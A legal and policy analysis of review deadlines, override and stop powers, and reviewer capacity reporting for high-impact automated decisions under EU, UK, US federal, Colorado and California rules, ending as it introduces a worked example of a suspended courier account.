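# Deadlines for human review, recorded stop powers and reviewer capacity reporting in high-impact automated decisions

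## The three duties and the laws that could carry them

An automated decision is one about a person that software makes or shapes enough to affect the outcome. Banks use them for loans, employers for hiring and dismissal, public agencies for benefits, and online platforms for suspending accounts. A decision is high-impact when its effects are legal or similarly serious, though each law draws that line differently. Many laws now give people a right to have a human review the result, but far fewer specify how quickly the reviewer must answer, what the reviewer may change, or how many reviewers an organisation must have available.

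The Biden White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding set of principles for automated systems, describes a fraud detection system for US unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged claimants whose files contained slight discrepancies. These claimants lost wages and tax refunds and had no chance to explain themselves to a person.

A bare right to human review might not have helped those claimants. The agency could have formally complied but taken eight months to answer while it kept the money. It could have assigned a reviewer who agreed that the flag was wrong but lacked the authority to remove it. Or it could have assigned only two reviewers to ten thousand flags.

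Three duties address these failures. A review deadline sets the time by which the organisation must finish the review and answer the person. A recorded stop power lets the reviewer override or stop the automated decision, with each use recorded. A capacity report is a published account of reviewer numbers, skills, workload, delays and outcomes. A law can contain any one of these duties without the others, and most do.

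### Basic terms

Human approval means that a person confirms or changes the software's output before a decision takes effect. Human review happens afterwards, usually because the affected person asked for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on approval. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains that an operator can still prevent the harm at that stage.

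The difference between human approval and human review has legal consequences. California's privacy regulations cover software that substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Human approval can therefore exempt a decision from the rules, including their remedy of human review, which gives businesses a reason to describe whatever their staff do as approval.

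An override replaces the software's result in a single case. Stop power is the authority, and the technical means, to pause or shut down the system for everyone. An override can correct a wrong flag for one claimant, but somebody with stop power must step in to keep the same fault from affecting later claimants. When the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. An override record stores who overrode or stopped what, when, why and with what effect.

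Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It differs from fear of overriding the system, though both leave the wrong result in place. In another case from the White House blueprint, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system. A clear, recorded power to override helps people in their position, but it does much less for a reviewer who never notices the error.

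The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, calls the organisation that supplies an AI system the "provider" and the one that uses it to make decisions the "deployer". Colorado's equivalent of a provider is a "developer". The distinction matters because the provider usually has to build the pause control, while the reviewers are usually the deployer's staff.

### Two senses of "timed"

A rule that human review must be "timed" can mean a deadline, which limits how long the affected person waits. It can also mean a minimum time that a reviewer must spend on each case, which is meant to guard against cursory review.

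With a fixed number of staff, the two pull against each other. Take an agency with five reviewers, each of whom has six hours a day for cases. Together they have 1,800 minutes. At 30 minutes a case they finish 60 cases a day. If 90 people a day ask for review, the backlog grows by 30 a day, and after 20 working days 600 people are waiting, which is ten days' work for the whole team. The agency can meet its deadline without hiring anyone if it cuts the average review to 20 minutes. At 180 requests a day it would have to cut the average to ten. In general,

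longest sustainable average review time = total reviewer minutes per day ÷ requests per day.

A deadline on its own therefore encourages rushed reviews, and cases pile up if there is only a minimum review time. Outsiders cannot tell a well-staffed office from a hurried one if they see only that the agency answered everybody on time. Figures on reviewers and workload would show the difference, which is the main argument for adding a capacity report to the other two duties.

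Businesses have noticed the same tension. In Colorado's rulemaking, CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected to a right to human review, with a 30-day deadline, for routine operational matters. It argued that staff would spend time on low-stakes requests and have less left for people who had suffered serious harm. CCIA wanted narrower duties, but it is right that making fewer decisions reviewable would relieve the pressure on staff, as would hiring more reviewers.

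Colorado may also let a deployer refuse human review because it employs too few reviewers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's new act on automated decisions, grants human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed in August list seven factors for judging what is reasonable, including the deployer's size and capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. Under the draft, no single factor decides the matter, and the deployer must prove its case with specific evidence. The draft also presumes review to be reasonable where someone has suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Even so, a shortage of reviewers would count in the deployer's favour, although the rules could equally treat it as a point against the deployer.

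### How binding each kind of instrument is

The three duties can appear in texts with very different legal force. A statute, passed by a legislature, binds everyone within its scope. Colorado's act is a statute, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and it creates no new right for individuals to sue. An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, works like a statute and applies directly in every member state, while an EU "directive" requires member states to pass their own laws.

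In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. It is also binding, but only as far as the statute allows, and that limit is already in dispute in Colorado. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October version of the rules on human review goes beyond the act, reading the act to require only a trained reviewer with authority to override. That reading is too narrow, because the act's definition also requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence, understand how the output came about, and not default to it.

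In the United States, a government directive is an instruction from the executive branch to its own agencies. The main example for AI is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Agencies must follow it, but a later administration can withdraw it, and people outside government generally cannot sue to enforce it.

Regulators' guidance has even less force. It explains how an authority understands good practice or the law, and the EDPS paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law attaches consequences to them. Under the AI Act, a system is presumed to comply if its provider follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard.

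Contracts bind only the parties, but they can settle practical matters the law leaves open, such as whether a deployer can pause a vendor's system or see its logs. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems and most of their component suppliers to specify technical access and assistance in a written agreement. A person refused a loan is not a party to this agreement and will rarely be able to enforce it.

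### What the main instruments contain

The table marks a duty as present where the instrument itself contains it, even in weak form.

| Instrument | Review deadline | Override or stop power | Capacity report | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes | Override, by implication | No | Yes, since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Both | No | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
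| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms) | "Timely", no fixed date | Override | Yes, for very large platforms | Yes, in full since 2024 |
| EU Platform Work Directive (delivery, ride-hailing and similar work) | Yes | Override; stop in some cases | No, though platforms must have enough staff | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Not in the act | Override | No | From 1 January 2027 |
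| California privacy regulations | Yes, for appeals | Override | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | "Timely", no fixed date | Both | No | Yes |
| US federal health insurance rules | Yes | Override | Partly: delays and outcomes | Yes |

None of the eight laws contains all three duties in full. Deadlines and override powers are fairly common, stop powers are rarer, and capacity reports are the rarest. Only the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish figures on their human reviewers, and that requirement covers content moderation on the largest platforms, not decisions about credit or benefits.

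The White House's 2022 blueprint combined all three duties. It called for staffing that matched the stakes and regular checks that review was timely. When a reviewer overruled the software, the organisation was to enter the new decision throughout the system and reverse the effects of the old one. Organisations were also to publish the number and type of requests for review, and the mean and maximum waiting times. The blueprint remains a useful specification, but it never had legal force.

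Some of the gaps in the table are open to interpretation. Colorado's act does not mention override records, but it requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. Because a valid review needs a reviewer who has authority and does not default to the output, a regulator could plausibly insist on a record of what each reviewer decided and why. A deployer could just as plausibly object that the act's examples, such as version identifiers and changelogs, concern the software. The 45-day limit that the Colorado Attorney General proposed in the August draft does not supply the missing deadline for human review, because it applies to requests to see or correct personal data.

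The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan was still treating 1 January as the date for both Colorado and California.

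### The changed AI Act timetable

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems include Article 14, on human oversight, and the deployer's duties when using such a system. They were to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 to systems built into regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of those dates, and moved both:

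- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and toys.

Most high-impact decisions belong to the stand-alone group. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the harmonised standards not being ready, which left companies with no settled benchmark for showing compliance.

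If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in 2027 and doesn't change the design could go on using it for years without the oversight features that a new product would need. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Cooley lists 2030 as the new deadline for public-authority systems in general, but the European Union placed it in the paragraph on systems already in use. Under that text, a stand-alone benefits system that first enters service in 2028 has to comply from the start.

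The Omnibus also loosened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Requirements for reviewers' competence therefore come largely from the high-risk rules, which apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an EU resident whose loan application is refused by software alone must rely mainly on the GDPR, which provides for human intervention and a reply by a deadline but gives no one the power to stop the system.

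## Which automated decisions the rules cover

A review deadline or a reviewer's power to override helps a rejected applicant or tenant only if the law covers the decision. Coverage usually depends on how serious the decision is and how much the software contributed to it. The laws largely treat decisions about jobs and loans as serious enough, but they differ much more in the level of software contribution they require.

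A hiring example shows the differences. A company receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs. Software scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a clerk rejects everyone below 60. The clerk is allowed to override the score but never has. An applicant who scored 57 wants a person to reconsider her application.

### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of processing with a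 significant effect, so whether Article 22 covers the applicant's case depends on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

A literal reading of that word would defeat her claim, because a clerk rejected her. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice took a wider view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

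The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under the rules on automated decisions to explain the score, and the bank would generally be unable to explain it.

If an outside vendor scores the warehouse applicants, the vendor's scoring is therefore probably the decision. This gives the applicant limited help, since the vendor can correct a score but cannot hire her. If the company runs the software itself, the judgment applies less clearly, because it concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. Guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 covers most of this situation. It treats a decision as solely automated when a person routinely applies the software's result without actually influencing the outcome. The applicant should be covered either way, though the company holds the evidence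 of how the clerk works. The Court also set no figure for how often a recipient must follow a score before it draws "strongly" on it.

The EU has not adopted the proposed changes to Article 22. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, in a separate package from the AI Act amendments. They would have rewritten the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a first compromise among the member states that appeared to drop this restructuring. The Council of the EU's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that the next compromise kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions. That compromise also added a clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

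The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position. If the April wording survives, the threshold will still be whether a decision is "solely" automated. The company could more easily justify rejecting people without a clerk's involvement, but it would still owe them human intervention on request.

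### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. The score comes from profiling and the clerk adds nothing to it, so the British rules should cover the applicant.

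*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account. Ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, and so widen or narrow the test without a new Act. The test matters more because the 2025 Act limits the general restriction on solely automated decisions mainly to those using sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, people depend on safeguards such as human intervention.

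California's regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Human approval takes a decision outside the rules only if the person analyses the output together with other relevant information. If a clerk rejects applicants based on the software's output alone, the technology is covered. If the clerk studied every applicant's file and agreed with the software each time, the rules would not apply, even though the same people would be rejected.

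A job or rental applicant may have no right to an opt-out or a human appeal under California's rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Many small employers and landlords meet none of these conditions. A covered employer also need not offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception does not cover landlords' decisions about tenants.

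### Tests of influence in Colorado and federal agencies

Colorado's act applies when software is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. To meet this two-part test, the software's output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Neither part of the test depends on the clerk's role. The act covers hiring and residential leases, so it applies to both the job applicant and a tenant rejected in the same way. The attorney general may refine the test through presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

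The federal memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets a higher threshold. It defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, employment or housing. AI can meet this definition with or without human oversight, but AI used in a decision process does not meet it if the output is not a principal basis for what the agency does. The phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an agency cannot avoid the definition merely by showing that its staff also considered something else.

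The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover the warehouse company. It would cover the applicant if a federal agency ran the same hiring process. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening or for decisions on access to public housing. An agency official who concludes that such a use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. A private company that decides its clerk is sufficiently involved under California's rules does not have to publish anything comparable.

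### The AI Act's list of uses

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, before it is used. Annex III lists the high-risk uses outside regulated products, and its recruitment entry includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Researchers working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo applied this to a process much like the warehouse company's. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), describes software that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, while human resources staff make the final decision. The paper treats the system as high-risk despite that human step.

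Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
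- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

Software that puts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption. The warehouse software cannot, because it scores applicants' suitability, which is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is never exempt.

A rejected tenant is in a weaker position because Annex III has no entry for private lettings. The list does include software that assesses a tenant's creditworthiness, and its entry for public benefits could cover a system that allocates public housing. Software that predicts whether someone will damage a flat probably falls outside the list, even if the landlord follows every score. The Commission can add uses to the list and must review it each year.

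The provider first classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities, and must document its reasoning if it relies on the exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent a provider from avoiding high-risk status by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its examples or marketing. The draft also notes that a company can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could therefore be responsible as the provider.

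The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The consultancy Management Solutions notes in *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that they address human involvement and the Article 6(3) exemption. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft.

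### The incentive to add a nominal human

The table compares the warehouse process with one in which a recruiter weighs the score against an interview and references, and often departs from the score.

| Test | Clerk always follows the score | Recruiter weighs the score with other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" automated | Covered | Probably not covered |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Not covered |
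| California: "substantially replaces" | Covered if the business is large enough, but perhaps with no right of appeal | Not covered |
| Colorado: "materially influence" | Covered | Covered if the score affects the outcome |
| M-25-21: "a principal basis" | Covered if a federal agency is hiring | Arguable, and only for a federal agency |
| AI Act: listed use | High-risk | High-risk |

Under the GDPR and the British and Californian rules, the company can escape its duties by changing what the clerk does, and it may also be able to do so by changing only its description of the clerk's work. If glancing at a score and pressing "confirm" takes 15 seconds, 2,000 applications take a little over eight hours. Reading each file for 15 minutes would take 500 hours. If a regulator cannot tell whether the clerk read the files or only confirmed the scores, the company can get the same exemption with a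 sixtieth of the labour.

*SCHUFA*, the British word "meaningful" and California's conditions are all aimed at the eight-hour version. But each makes coverage depend on how the clerk worked, and a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection. Even a record of perfect agreement with the software doesn't show how the clerk worked, because the clerk may have read every file and found the scores sound.

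Colorado's test gives a company no reason to add a clerk just to avoid the rules, because the score still influences the outcome. The AI Act's list doesn't either, because adding a clerk doesn't change the software's purpose.

A reasonable objection to an influence test is that it gives an employer no credit for having a careful recruiter make the decision. Both employers in the table would owe a rejected applicant in Colorado a chance at human review, and the careful one might have to take staff away from first decisions to provide it. But a regulator could take the recruiter's work into account when deciding how extensive the later review must be, without removing the applicant's right to ask for one.

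An influence test gives companies a reason to redescribe their software. Colorado excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person. The warehouse company might replace the score of 57 with a sentence saying that the applicant lacks relevant experience, and have the clerk reject everyone whose summary contains it. The act should still apply, because the exclusion does not cover a tool whose recommendation or "other inference" materially influences the decision. A regulator can settle that dispute by reading the tool's outputs, which is easier than working out how much thought a clerk gave to each file.

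Coverage under some rules also depends on the type of software. The AI Act defines an "AI system" as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so a scoring table written by a person may not qualify. M-25-21 also excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules. The GDPR has no such limit, and Colorado's definition covers computation in general, except for listed tools such as calculators and some spreadsheets.

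### Decisions that remain outside

Colorado's act excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, content moderation, cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance, advertising and search. It also exempts most organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions. As a result, many patients will get much less protection than they would expect from seeing health care on the act's list of covered subjects.

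The fraud exclusion could matter most, because a fraud flag can stop a payment as effectively as a refusal. Its scope is uncertain because the text mentions identity verification, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law", and a company could read the exclusion as covering any anti-fraud software, even software that no law requires.

M-25-21, by contrast, presumes that detecting fraud in government services and restricting protected speech are high-impact uses, although it exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and small pilot projects. However, it applies only to federal agencies, and states run unemployment insurance. A Colorado claimant whom software wrongly flagged for fraud, as happened to the claimants in the White House blueprint, could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

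## Deadlines for reviewing a contested decision

When a delivery platform suspends a courier's account, the courier loses income every day until someone lifts the suspension. A review deadline is meant to limit that loss.

Even when the deadline is a fixed number of days, how long the courier waits also depends on when the count starts, what pauses or extends it, what counts as an answer, and whether the suspension stays in force during the review.

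| Law | What starts the clock | Time for the review | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Receipt of the request | Two weeks | None |
| GDPR | Receipt of the request | One month | Two more months, with reasons |
| California privacy regulations | Receipt of the appeal | 45 days | 45 more days, with reasons |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | Receipt of the request | 30 days | Yes, for good reason |
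| EU Digital Services Act | Not specified | "Timely" | Not specified |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not specified | "Timely" | Not specified |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Not specified | No number in the act | Not specified |

### Starting, pausing and extending the clock

In all four laws that set a numerical time limit, the limit runs from when the organisation receives the request. This makes a breach easy to prove, because the courier needs only the date the request arrived and the date of the answer. But the days before the request don't count, and someone who doesn't know why an account stopped working may need time to write the request.

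A deadline can also run from the decision itself. The Colorado General Assembly's act gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to describe it in plain language, explain what part the software played, and tell the person how to ask for human review. A person who first learns of the right to review from that notice may already have waited a month.

Deadlines are usually paused because of doubts about identity. Under the GDPR, an organisation with reasonable doubts can ask for proof of who is making the request. EU data protection authorities' guidance on access requests accepts that the one-month deadline can be paused until the person replies, provided the organisation asked promptly. This could be a problem for a courier whose account was suspended after a failed selfie check, because the platform could pause the deadline by demanding proof of identity, which is already in dispute.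 California's 45 days keep running during verification, but a business that cannot verify the person within that time may refuse the request.

Article 12(3) of the GDPR sets the one-month limit and also allows the longest extension in the table, two more months. The organisation can use it if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The same guidance treats a sudden surge in requests as a possible reason for an extension. A large company cannot extend the deadline merely because it always receives many requests, so a permanent shortage of reviewers should not justify routine extensions.

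California requires a business to confirm within ten business days that it has received the appeal and to explain how it will handle it. With the full extension, the business can take 90 days to answer. The confirmation at least gives the person a dated record to use if the business later disputes when the response period began.

South Korea's 30-day deadline applies to fully automated decisions. A person can refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and the organisation must then generally either not apply it or have a human decide again. This right does not cover decisions based on consent, a contract or a specific law, but the person can still ask for an explanation or ask the organisation to consider their views. A Korean courier whose account depends on a contract may therefore receive an answer within 30 days but no new decision.

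### What counts as an answer, and what happens meanwhile

An organisation can nominally meet a deadline by sending an acknowledgement, so the law has to define what the organisation must send by then. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A message telling a courier only that the platform has checked the case and stands by its decision would not meet that standard.

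The GDPR's wording is looser. Within the month, the organisation must inform the person of the "action taken" on the request. If it takes no action, it must explain why and say that the person can complain to a regulator or go to court. The text does not expressly require a reasoned decision on the merits, so an organisation might try to comply by writing that it has passed the request to a colleague. That should not be enough, because the person asked for human intervention and nobody has yet intervened.

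None of the laws in the table automatically suspends the contested decision during the review. The GDPR comes closest, because a person who disputes the accuracy of personal data can require the organisation to restrict use of the data while it checks them. This might prevent a platform from relying on a disputed location record, but it doesn't clearly oblige the platform to reopen the account.

That omission can harm a worker more than a slightly longer deadline would. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites the survey as evidence of how easily workers can lose their income. The survey relies on workers' own reports, so it does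 not give an error rate for platforms in general, but it is reason enough to doubt that a suspension should always stand until the review is over.

Lifting a suspension on request would be dangerous in some cases, such as when a passenger has accused a driver of assault, but not when a courier was suspended for declining too many orders. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, Wray (2026) argues that an order to give platform workers employment contracts should take effect while the platform challenges it, because a court can reverse the order later. By the same reasoning, a platform could usually reopen a courier's account during the review, since it can close the account again if the original decision proves right.

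### Two weeks for platform workers

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive has the shortest limit in the table. It applies to decisions that software takes or supports, so a courier does not have to show that the decision was "solely" automated. The directive's preamble also extends the right to explanation to "the lack of a decision". Wray gives the example of shadow-banning, in which the account stays open but the platform offers the courier no work.

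If a platform suspends a courier's account, it must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The courier can discuss those reasons with a contact person at the platform who has the competence, training and authority to do this. The courier can also request a review, directly or through a representative where national law allows. The platform must reply without undue delay and within two weeks of receiving the request.

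A separate deadline applies if the decision infringed the courier's rights, for example by discriminating or misusing personal data. The platform must then correct the decision without delay and within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Wray takes this to mean the original decision, which is the natural reading. Oddly, the correction can then be due before the reply to a review request. If the courier asks for a review on day 10, the reply is due by day 24, but the correction was due by day 14. In a shadow-banning case, there may be no adoption date. The European Union's consolidated version, which incorporates a correction from February 2025, keeps the same wording.

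Where correction is not possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. The better reading is that a platform that has not reopened an account by day 14 has missed the deadline and must still reopen it, because correction is still possible on day 20. A platform might argue that it owes only money after day 14, and Wray's summary lends some support to that by describing compensation as the remedy when it is too late to correct the problem. National lawmakers could settle the point by stating that the duty to correct continues after two weeks. They could not start the two-week limit at the platform's reply, because that would give platforms longer than the directive allows.

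Article 11 excludes self-employed people, including some couriers, who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediary services. These workers do not get its fixed deadline, because the 2019 regulation only requires the services it covers to handle complaints within a "reasonable" time. Self-employment alone does not exclude a worker from Article 11.

Subcontracting can also make it unclear when the deadline starts to run. A courier may have a contract with a fleet company while the delivery platform runs the software. If the courier sends the request to the fleet company, the platform might claim that its two weeks began only when the request reached it. Wray argues that the directive's promise of equal protection for subcontracted workers requires the two companies to cooperate, so that asking for a review is no harder for them than for people working directly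 for the platform. A national law could implement this by starting the two weeks when either company receives the request.

### How many countries met the deadline

Only four of the 27 member states had transposed the directive into national law by 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) takes this count from the news site EUobserver and adds that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries, leaving out Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

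Haász does not report whether any of the four countries changed the two-week period. The directive lets member states shorten it, because they can adopt rules more favourable to workers, but not lengthen it. Unions and employers can agree different arrangements on some matters, such as consultation about new systems, but not on human review. According to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, unions warn that some governments plan to use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour laws.

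The delay matters to couriers in the other 23 countries because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains the right. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but they would struggle to read a two-week limit into a law that has none. The EU Court of Justice can fine countries for late transposition, as it fined Germany €34 million over the whistleblower directive, but these fines do not restore couriers' accounts.

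A late law could still improve on the directive. *A window of opportunity at risk* (Witzak, 2026) argues that Germany should go beyond defining who counts as an employee and adopt enforceable rights to explanation and human review, with safeguards against unexplained deactivation. The most useful addition for a suspended courier would be a rule on whether the account stays closed during the two-week review period.

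### Laws that require "timely" review

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act applies when an online platform removes content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The user has at least six months to complain from the day the platform informs them of the decision. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

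The act thus gives users a fixed deadline for complaining but sets none for the platform's answer. It does give the independent bodies that settle disputes outside court a deadline, normally 90 days and up to 180 in highly complex cases. Since EU lawmakers set limits even for difficult content disputes, they could have done the same for the platforms' own reviews, where there are far more complaints but many are simpler.

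Federal agencies covered by memorandum M-25-21 must, where appropriate, offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal. A single deadline for all federal programmes would be hard to set, because a week may be too long for someone who needs emergency shelter but reasonable for a business seeking a grant. An agency can instead set and publish a deadline for each of its programmes. If another law already sets a time limit for appeals against the same decision, the memorandum does not override it.

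Colorado's act sets no standard, even a general one, for how quickly a review must happen. Any specific deadline would have to come from the attorney general's rules, and CCIA has already opposed a 30-day limit for routine matters. If the final rules set no deadline, the attorney general could still argue that a review completed after a job has gone to someone else is not the "opportunity" for reconsideration that the act requires. The deployer would reply that the legislature set a deadline for explanations and chose not to set one for reviews.

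### The case for a number, and for flexibility

If the deadline is a fixed number of days, the courier can tell exactly when the platform has broken the law. A fixed deadline is also easy to enforce. A regulator can take 10,000 requests, compare the date of each with the date of the reply, and find every late one without reading a file. To show that reviews were not "timely", the regulator would first have to establish how long each kind of case should take, which the platform knows far more about than anyone outside it.

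The argument for flexible deadlines is that some cases take longer to review. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, describes a video of a Pakistani politician's speech that Meta's automated systems flagged 45 times. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke Meta's rules. Policy and subject experts then decided that it did not, and Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, which agreed. A deadline long enough for a first review may be too short for a dispute that needs specialists.

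Short deadlines also risk hasty reviews. Vargas Penagos cites research by Crootof and colleagues that lists slowing a system down among the reasons for putting a person in it. A short deadline works against that purpose, and an organisation can always meet it by spending less time on each case, as the staffing arithmetic at the start showed. But an undefined standard such as "timely" does not protect careful review either. An organisation that wants to save money can still rush reviews or leave them in a queue, and the affected person will find it harder to object to the delay without a fixed deadline.

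When a deadline is fixed, the last permitted day tends to become the normal day to reply. A platform may need only ten minutes to see that it has confused two couriers with the same name, yet leave the request until day 13. To prevent this, the Platform Work Directive and the GDPR require a reply "without undue delay" as well as within the limit. But a regulator will find it hard to prove undue delay on day 13 unless it can see when somebody first opened the file.

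The case for a fixed time limit is stronger when waiting itself causes harm, such as when someone has lost an income or a home. Difficult cases should then be handled with tiered deadlines, which set different limits for different situations. The GDPR and California's rules already do this in a simple way by allowing extensions. However, the organisation decides whether a case is difficult, and the affected person suffers the effects of the longer wait.

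A better arrangement would set the tiers by the harm of waiting, which an outsider can usually see from the type of decision. For a suspended account, a law might require:

- within three working days, a human decision on whether the suspension should continue during the review;
- within two weeks, a full written answer;
- for a difficult case, one extension of two weeks, available only if the platform reopens the account in the meantime.

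The numbers are illustrative and matter less than the condition on the extension. A platform that wanted extra time would have to reopen the courier's account, so the courier would not stay locked out while waiting. There would need to be an exception for cases where reopening the account would put someone in danger. Platforms would be tempted to use it too often, so they should have to give a specific written reason each time. A regulator could then check how often they used the exception and whether the final reviews supported their reasons.

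### One suspended account under three laws

Suppose software suspends a courier's account on Wednesday 3 February 2027, without human involvement, after wrongly flagging her for failing to deliver several orders. She asks for a review a week later. The table shows what would happen in an EU country that has transposed the Platform Work Directive, in one that has not, and in Colorado.

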